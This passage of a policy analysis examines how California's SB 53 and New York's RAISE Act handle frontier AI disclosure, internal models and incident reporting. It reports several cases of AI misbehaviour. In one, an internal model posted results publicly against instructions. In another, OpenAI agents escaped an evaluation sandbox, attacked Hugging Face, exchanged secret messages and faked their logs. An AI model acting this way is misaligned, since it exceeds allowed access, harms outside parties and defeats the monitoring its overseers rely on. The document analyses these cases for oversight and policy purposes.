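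Anthropic sets a more precise threshold for the automation of AI research in a separate, voluntary document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Outsiders could debate whether a model meets that rate, though they would still have to agree on how to measure progress.

### What happens when a company rewrites its policy?

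One objection to enforcing a company's own promises is that the company can change them. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. Two months later, it publicly dropped the industry's best-known commitment.

Since 2023, Anthropic had described its scaling policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures were not ready. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic dropped this implied pause on 24 February 2026. It also turned a security standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry, and would no longer promise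 to meet it alone. Finally, it removed a lower threshold for automated research, reached when a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, along with a promise to make an affirmative case at that point that the risks were acceptable.

SB 53 did not prevent this, apparently because the law applies to another document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and the company had already made the Frontier Compliance Framework the document it uses to comply with the law. OpenAI similarly keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new one. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a policy that the law does not require it to follow. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what the company says there about its current practices, but openly withdrawing a promise is not a false statement.

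If the scaling policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have required the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended them in a detailed post, so the law would have required little or nothing more. SB 53 has some value because it can prevent a company from dropping a commitment in secret, but it can't make the company keep the commitment.

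Anthropic's new scaling policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. The Frontier Compliance Framework, as Anthropic described it in December, covers all three, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would make them hard to leave out of the framework.

There is a good case for letting companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause. It also argued that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later became more positive. They thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow, and they noted that the old policy already had an escape clause in a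 footnote. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic undertook to publish every three to six months and which cover some internal models as well as public ones. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and that Anthropic would still be judging its own progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A legislature could not revise a statute at that pace, and a threshold written into law in 2025 might already be measuring the wrong thing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also argues that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, while government checks their claims, because companies hold much of the expertise. Its writers include Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic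 and co-led the California Report that proposed this approach. The report still treats the level of detail in frameworks as a decision California has yet to make.

This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting a company publish a change after making it. California could let companies rewrite their frameworks and still require 30 days' notice before a weaker version took effect, which would give employees, researchers and officials time to object. The current law also gives a company a reason to promise less, because it risks a penalty for breaking a demanding framework but not for writing an easy one.

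## Must a company reveal models it uses only internally, or new capabilities as it finds them?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists or what it can do. A large frontier developer must publish a general policy on internal use and send the state a confidential summary of its own risk assessments, normally every three months.

### What the laws require for internal models

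Only two of the framework's ten subjects mention internal use, and one of those applies only when a company decides to use a model "extensively" in-house. The California Legislature did not define "extensively", and the New York State Senate copied the word, so each company decides when a trial by a few engineers becomes extensive use. A reader of the framework can learn that the company tests models before using them widely, but not whether it is using one now.

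The confidential summaries could contain much more. California lets a company replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, such as twice a year, if it tells Cal OES in writing. From 2027, a company making the same change in New York will need the DFS office to agree.

The company has a lot of control over what the summary contains. If it did no assessment in a quarter, it has nothing to summarise, although it may have broken its framework by skipping one. Neither law requires the summary to name the model, give its test scores or say how many people and AI agents are using it. The summary has to cover only catastrophic risk, so it could leave out that a model had doubled the speed of the company's research if the company saw no such risk in it. However, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk appears to cover the summaries, and a company that fails to send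 one can face a civil penalty.

Companies file the summaries through a secure portal that also takes incident reports and is described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both laws require the state office to review developers' incident reports, but neither requires it to review the summaries.

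New York's officials can do more with what they receive. The DFS office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's equivalent clause covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether the Governor or the Legislature would see one. Cal OES's annual report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. New York's annual report starts a year later and may include anything the DFS office considers relevant to frontier model safety, possibly including trends in internal use.

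Developers below the revenue threshold have neither duty. A well-funded company that sells nothing could therefore use a frontier model internally for years without publishing or filing anything, unless it had a critical safety incident.

### Why the transparency report waits for release

A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and giving a model to outside evaluators does not count as deployment. METR could therefore test an internal model for months without the company having to publish anything.

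This resembles the way governments regulate ordinary products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) uses crash tests for cars, checks for choking hazards in toys, and clinical trials as comparisons. Testing before release makes sense for those products because most of the danger is to the people who use them. California's earlier transparency law took the same approach to training data, requiring documentation only for AI systems that the public can use.

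METR argued that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public just by having it. Someone could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model. A model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers. People who study dangerous pathogens are expected to take strong security measures long before there is a product, and METR wanted the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It added that developing such a model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent.

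The legislators accepted much of this, since their definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model and using it internally. They still made release the trigger for telling the public, which has the practical advantage that anyone can check a release date. Internal use often begins gradually, with a few employees trying a model that is still changing in training, so a law triggered by internal use would have to define when that model becomes a new one. Drafting such a rule is possible, since New York's original bill counted a company's own use as deployment, apart from training and evaluation. But enforcing it would probably require someone to inspect the company's records.

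### Models that nobody outside knows about

Companies use models internally before announcing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Secure AI Now, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that the gap between internal use and release is often months.

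The attack on Hugging Face is a more worrying example. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named, had played a key role in the attack alongside the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had since deactivated the unreleased model. The public might never have heard of it if it had not helped to attack another company.

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a different internal model, which can work on one problem for a very long time. In May 2026 it announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that during limited internal use the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring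 and then let employees use the model again.

One of those failures had effects outside the company. OpenAI had told the model to post a result only to an internal Slack channel, but the model also posted it to a public code repository. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 later built on the method too, during testing by an outside company.

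OpenAI was candid about this, and its account would help other developers. But it restored access several weeks before it told the public, so outsiders could not comment beforehand on whether the new safeguards were good enough. Neither law gave them a right to know about the pause or the decision to end it. OpenAI would have had to mention the episode, in a confidential summary, only if it had treated the behaviour as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

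### How far a delay puts the public behind

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically hold a new capability for 3 to 9 months before announcing it. This delay matters more the faster AI improves. One common measure of AI progress is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If time horizons double every D months and a company holds a capability for L months, its best internal model's time horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D) by the time the public hears about it.

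If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) during a 3-month delay and about 4.8 (2^(9/4)) during a 9-month delay. If the newly announced model can do a ten-hour task, the company's latest one could do a task of about 17 to 48 hours.

Both inputs are uncertain. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, uses a doubling time of roughly seven months for software tasks, which lowers the range to between 1.3 and 2.4. But if automated research cut the doubling time from four months to two, the range would be 2.8 to 23, because halving the doubling time squares the factor. The calculation also assumes that the company keeps improving its internal models at the usual rate, and it doesn't cover abilities that time horizons measure badly.

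Officials could learn sooner from the quarterly summaries, depending on when the company finds the capability. Suppose a large developer sends summaries to both states at the end of each calendar quarter. It finds a major new capability on 2 January 2027, just after sending a summary, and releases the model nine months later. The time horizon doubles every four months.

| Date | What the developer must send or publish | Best internal time horizon, compared with 2 January |
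|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2027 | Nothing | 1 |
| 31 March | Confidential summary to each state | 1.7 times |
| 30 June | Confidential summary to each state | 2.8 times |
| 30 September | Confidential summary to each state | 4.7 times |
| 2 October (release) | Public transparency report | 4.8 times |

Officials would have had three summaries before the public got anything. If the company had released the model after three months instead, the only summary would have arrived two days before the public report. Officials could also learn of a capability sooner, since one found on 30 March might be in the next day's summary. If discoveries are spread evenly over the quarter, officials wait about six weeks on average, and the internal time horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 in that time.

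This optimistic version assumes that the company assessed the capability promptly, decided it was relevant to catastrophic risk from internal use, and described it clearly enough for an official to understand. If the company had chosen to report every six months and New York had agreed, there would have been no March or September summary.

### OpenAI's early warning about Astra

OpenAI told the public about a dangerous capability of its Astra model much sooner than either law would have required. People outside the company had first heard of Astra a few days before, when OpenAI published the model's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

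On the evening of 6 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as the two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

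By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the results behind that judgement, including that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also disclosed that OpenAI had held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had stricter safeguards, and had restarted one on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

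SB 53 did not require a public summary of the risk assessments until that last date, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. A developer that sends its summaries to Cal OES at the end of each calendar quarter would not have had to send anything until 30 September, when the model was already on sale.

The August announcement was very close to the notice Kokotajlo and Ball asked for in 2024. OpenAI used a threshold from its own safety plan, named the capability before release and did not have to reveal how it trained the model. This is good evidence that a company can give such notice quickly, at least for a cyber capability it already has tests for.

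OpenAI's announcement is weaker evidence that companies will keep disclosing new capabilities. OpenAI made it within a month of the Hugging Face attack, when it had an obvious reason to show it was being careful. Advanced hacking skill is also a selling point to companies that want to find flaws in their own systems. A developer might be slower to announce that a model had become good at deceiving its testers. When OpenAI wrote in detail about Astra, it still had not publicly named the other model from the attack. Outsiders also can't tell whether Astra showed signs of its abilities before the tests OpenAI described.

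OpenAI could bind itself to the practice by promising it in its SB 53 framework, but neither law requires a company to make such a promise.

### How much of the research AI is doing

Neither law requires a company to disclose how much of its AI research it has automated. The Institute for Progress reached the same conclusion in an August 2026 report on automated AI research. The institute wrote the report in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

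Outside researchers would find the information useful because they disagree about what automation has done so far. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a new, faster trend in capabilities, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The Institute listed figures that might help settle the question:

- how the number of human researchers is changing compared with the use of AI in research;
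- how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to experiments designed by people;
- how often a person reviews or corrects the AI's work, for each type of task;
- how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones on the same tests.

The last of these would replace the guess of 3 to 9 months with a measurement, and it resembles the public leaderboard Kokotajlo proposed in 2025.

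Anthropic has volunteered some figures of this kind. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review had become the bottleneck. In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic still supervises that work, and it used its own models to produce the ratings.

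The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent took six months, during which a large developer would normally send Cal OES two summaries. Neither would have had to include the figure, because the law requires the summaries to cover catastrophic risk, not automation. The public knows about the change because Anthropic chose to measure it and publish the result. Other developers do not have to publish a comparable figure, and Anthropic could stop if the numbers became embarrassing or the definition no longer suited it.

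Supporters of disclosure disagree about whether to make it compulsory. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the Institute's report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for companies to publish these figures but does not recommend a legal mandate. It suggests instead that employees press their managers and that industry bodies establish a norm. It reserves mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and model specifications.

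They do not explain in detail why they stop there, though they say elsewhere that governments should avoid creating regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse. A mandate would also have to define what it means for AI to "lead" a project, and companies could choose definitions that gave them a convenient answer. But Fist and colleagues think that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the industry-wide technical figures, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial worries. If they are right, a mandate would do companies little harm and would prevent the least open company from setting the standard.

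The federal AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on models used only internally, including any that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would go further by requiring quarterly figures, though the DFS office might already be able to ask for them under its rulemaking power.

### Telling officials without telling the public

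People cannot obtain the quarterly summaries through a public records request in either state. California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to official documents, and they said the summaries might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to reports required by one section of the act when the duty to report is in the next. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the intention is clear enough. Incident reports are exempt too, though CalMatters (2025) noted that officials can share them with California's governor and legislators.

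There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. METR accepted that hiding a model's existence protects it slightly from theft. It also compared a dangerous capability to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible researcher does not announce immediately. The Institute for Progress would share some sensitive information only with the US government, particularly information about breakthroughs that foreign companies have not made. A company may also be more candid with officials if journalists and competitors will not see its disclosures.

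In January 2024, the federal government invoked the Defense Production Act to gather information confidentially from frontier developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models, much like the summaries California requires.

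The state exemptions are too broad because they cover the whole summary, including any sentences that aren't sensitive. The legislators could have required a public version of each summary, with the same explained redactions they allow in frameworks and transparency reports, and they gave no separate reason for not doing so.

METR has shown that such a compromise can work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it spent a month assessing AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded publicly that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. It also stated that the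 redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. The exercise was voluntary and METR called it a pilot, but METR was able to warn the public about internal models without revealing the models' secrets.

The comparison with software flaws also suggests a time limit. Researchers who report a flaw privately usually publish it once the company has had time to fix it. Neither state sets a date when a summary becomes public, so the summary remains exempt from disclosure even after the company releases the model or stops using it.

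## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

Both laws also require developers to report serious accidents within days, because quarterly summaries would be too slow. This applies to models used internally as well as released ones.

Few events count, however. California's own officials concluded that even the attack on Hugging Face did not require a report.

### The four kinds of incident

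The definition of a critical safety incident in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in full, covers four kinds of event. New York's amended act, which Gounardes sponsored, repeats it. A developer must report when:

1. someone accesses, alters or copies the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
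4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weight theft and loss of control must be reported only if they kill or injure someone. One minor injury is enough, but other damage doesn't count, however large. If a thief copied a company's best model, the company would normally have nothing to report until the stolen model hurt someone. Neither law defines loss of control, so if a company's agents ignored instructions for an hour before an engineer stopped them, the company would have to decide for itself whether it had lost control.

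The item on catastrophic risk leaves unclear how much harm requires a report. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen that could have killed thousands but makes ten people ill. The state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised and caused harm, while the developer could reply that the catastrophe never happened. The developer's reading seems more natural, but under it this item would require a report only after the kind of disaster the law is supposed to help prevent.

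Only the deception item can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it is the closest thing to an early warning in the list. It applies only if the model deceives its own developer to escape the developer's controls, so lying to a customer or tricking another company's computers isn't enough. Because of the exception for evaluations, companies don't have to report every test in which researchers tempt a model to lie and it does.

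The last condition is the hardest to apply. A model that deletes an entry from its own activity log has shown that it will hide things, but an engineer would struggle to say whether this materially raises the chance of 50 deaths. The developer makes the first judgement, and officials are unlikely to hear of an event it decides not to report.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a broader range of incidents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, amendments had narrowed several categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a later analysis by the same committee.

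| Event | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | With death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer, outside a test for it | Always reportable | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
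| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage |

Wiener's summary was broader than the final text. In a 2025 press release on the California State Senate website, he gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Under the final text, a major cyberattack might have to cause a billion dollars of damage before a company must report it.

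### When the clock starts

In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has.

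New York nearly adopted California's rule. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. In negotiations, legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and a duty to report when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

The event that starts the deadline may matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence on 1 March that a runaway model has injured someone, and the company's investigators confirm it on 20 March. In New York, the deadline runs from 1 March, so the report is due by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it did not discover the incident until 20 March and so had until 4 April. SB 53 does not define discovery, so the Attorney General could respond that the engineer's evidence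 was enough.

In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the fixed 15-day reporting deadline because a company might not know all the facts by then. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. Both laws partly address these concerns by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more, but amending is optional, so a company can send a thin first report on time and never add to it.

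If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require it to tell an authority suited to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Neither law exempts the developer from also filing the ordinary report.

Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it is least likely to apply before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful. For example, if a developer lost control of a model that had got into a hospital's computers but had not yet injured anyone, the rule would not apply unless the event met another part of that definition. A sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

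### What a report contains and who sees it

The form that each state must provide asks for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The statutes do not require the developer to name the model, explain what went wrong, identify the victims or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. They also do not require it to warn the company whose systems its model entered.

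Cal OES receives the reports in California, and the DFS office receives them in New York. Members of the public can also report incidents, but neither office has to review those reports. In California, the public can use the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. California officials can forward reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

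Either state can accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. In New York, a developer using this option would still have to send the DFS office a copy of each federal report when filing it. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from developers that use the federal system.

The public may learn very little about incidents, since the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the states' yearly reports will describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form. If a developer reported an accident to Cal OES in February 2027, it might not appear in a yearly report until January 2028. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers might guess which one was involved, which could tempt officials to leave out details.

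By contrast, California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. A company hacked by an AI agent may therefore have to tell the public about the attack, while the agent's developer does not.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software. According to KQED, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they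 reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day, a date confirmed by a California State Assembly background paper. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

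On 10 August, two Assembly committees questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES at a hearing titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended the law to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

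For three of the four items, this is hard to dispute. Nobody has reported a death or an injury from the attack, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The deception item is less clear, because agents that fake their activity logs seem to be deceiving their developer to defeat its monitoring. KQED takes the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

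The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test were not close to causing mass casualties. The state could argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company, while hiding their activity, demonstrated a greater risk of a much worse attack. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings, so the most relevant evidence was not yet public. Cal OES's conclusion was reasonable, but the statute did not require it.

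### What Wiener and the Attorney General did next

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. By September, he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack and that events had proved its critics wrong. He said several provisions could have triggered the earlier bill but didn't identify which one applied. Newsom's office replied that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

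In early September, Wiener, Alex Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called the attack a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the leading companies to agree on a pact to pace AI development, with independent checks. They said AI was probably moving faster than governments could act.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had other powers, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. CBS News' *California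 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit also claims public nuisance. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

The lawsuit shows that a developer can face legal consequences under general consumer law for an incident outside SB 53's list. But consumer law does not require the developer to report the incident within days. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and much of what he knew came from OpenAI's own disclosures and from investigators OpenAI had let in.

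### How the deadlines would have worked

If the attack had qualified as a critical safety incident, the deadline for reporting it would have depended on when the time limit began to run. The table treats both laws as if they had been in force, although New York's was not.

| Possible starting point | Date | New York deadline (72 hours) | California deadline (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | May, exact day not public | 3 June at the latest | 15 June at the latest |
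| The attack on Hugging Face ends | 13 July | 16 July | 28 July |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The July dates make the deadlines look almost irrelevant. California's reporting period would most naturally have started on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day later. A requirement to report to Cal OES would have added a formal record and a penalty for not reporting, but it would not have made disclosure faster.

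The May date is more troubling. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity then. That activity may not have counted as an incident even under a broader law, since "irregular activity" could mean many things. But if a law had covered agents escaping from a test, and OpenAI had seen enough in May to believe this had happened, it would have had to file a report nearly four weeks before the attack, even under California's slower deadline.

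Outsiders can't easily tell when OpenAI knew enough. The company limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

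The Australian Medicare portal case shows the same problem more clearly. The access happened in June 2026, the company learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government in September. A law like California's would have set a deadline between 16 August and 15 September, depending on the day the company found out, and one like New York's would have set it between 4 August and 3 September. Those deadlines are only 12 days apart, while the company took at least a month to learn of the access. Neither law would have made it look sooner, because both deadlines start only when the developer learns something about an incident, and neither law requires continuous monitoring.

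### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

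OpenAI now wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

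The monitoring duty is the most useful part of the request because it addresses the delay before a developer notices an incident. The word "could" appears to extend the definition to failed attempts, including some near misses that SB 53 does not cover. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been a serious incident under this definition, since the agents got past another company's security and reached its production database.

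But the definition covers only harm to outsiders' secrets. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer about its own goals, or agents that passed secret messages inside OpenAI and faked their logs, until those agents threatened somebody else's systems. It might also not cover an attack that destroyed or altered an outsider's data without exposing anything confidential. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, which would give officials early notice only if the amended law also required developers to report what they found.

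OpenAI had an interest in a definition that fitted an accident that was already well known. It may still have been sincere, and it did more than its competitors by asking for regulation of its own worst failure. The rule would also bind those competitors, which could benefit OpenAI.

No such amendment had become law by late November 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session closed, leaving almost no time for a new bill. New York's RAISE Act 2.0, proposed two months later, mainly concerns other matters.

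### Should developers have to report near misses?

The Legislature's findings support a broader list. They describe incident reporting as a way to let government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Requiring reports only after an injury or a billion dollars of damage serves that purpose poorly. A model's escape from a test may reveal as much about its developer's controls when nobody is hurt as when someone is, because luck may be the only difference.

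People who expect AGI soon have a further reason to want near misses reported. If losing control of a very capable system could be irreversible, there may be no ordinary disaster to learn from first. Most of the evidence would then come from small failures of weaker systems, and a company with competitors close behind would have a reason to treat each one as an isolated bug.

Under the present rules, the public learns of most near misses only when a company volunteers them or a journalist finds out. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers might have had failures they had not disclosed. Meta later disclosed one. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. By November, Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known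 incidents and complained that OpenAI had not given detailed information about dozens of the others. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, blames this on a system in which developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents.

One argument for a narrow list is that the state has limited capacity to handle reports. Before SB 53 passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected Cal OES's continuing costs to be in the low millions of dollars a year at most, depending largely on staffing. Models under test cheat, ignore instructions and probe their surroundings often enough that a vague duty to report "unsafe behaviour" could produce an enormous number of reports, and an office of that size could miss a serious one among hundreds of trivial ones. Singer, Ziosi and their co-writers consider sorting incident reports by importance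 one of California's most important early decisions, though they also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Companies may also look less carefully for incidents if they must report whatever they find. The present laws already create a little of this incentive, because the reporting deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident. A broader list of reportable incidents would strengthen it unless the law also required monitoring, as OpenAI suggested. Confidentiality would also help, since companies have less to fear from reports their competitors will not read.

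These objections are good ones against a vague duty but much weaker against a list of specific events. An engineer does not need to estimate the chance of 50 deaths to recognise that an agent has left its sandbox, entered an outside organisation's systems without permission, or altered the logs used to monitor it. A state office could also handle eighty short reports, or several times as many if the true number across the industry is that much higher.

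The deadlines could differ by severity. A developer might have 72 hours to report a break-in at another organisation, while escapes that its own staff contained could go into the quarterly summary, with a count and a short description of each. New York's DFS office might be able to require some of this by rule, while California would probably need a new act. If OpenAI knew about the German website at the time, the state would have heard about it under this system several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

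## Which employees do the laws protect when they raise an alarm?

SB 53 protects any employee who reports that a frontier developer has broken the law. When employees report a danger but no law has been broken, it protects only those whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no protection for employees. Both laws still depend on insiders, because each company decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and often only its staff could tell officials that it decided wrongly.

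### Who may report what in California

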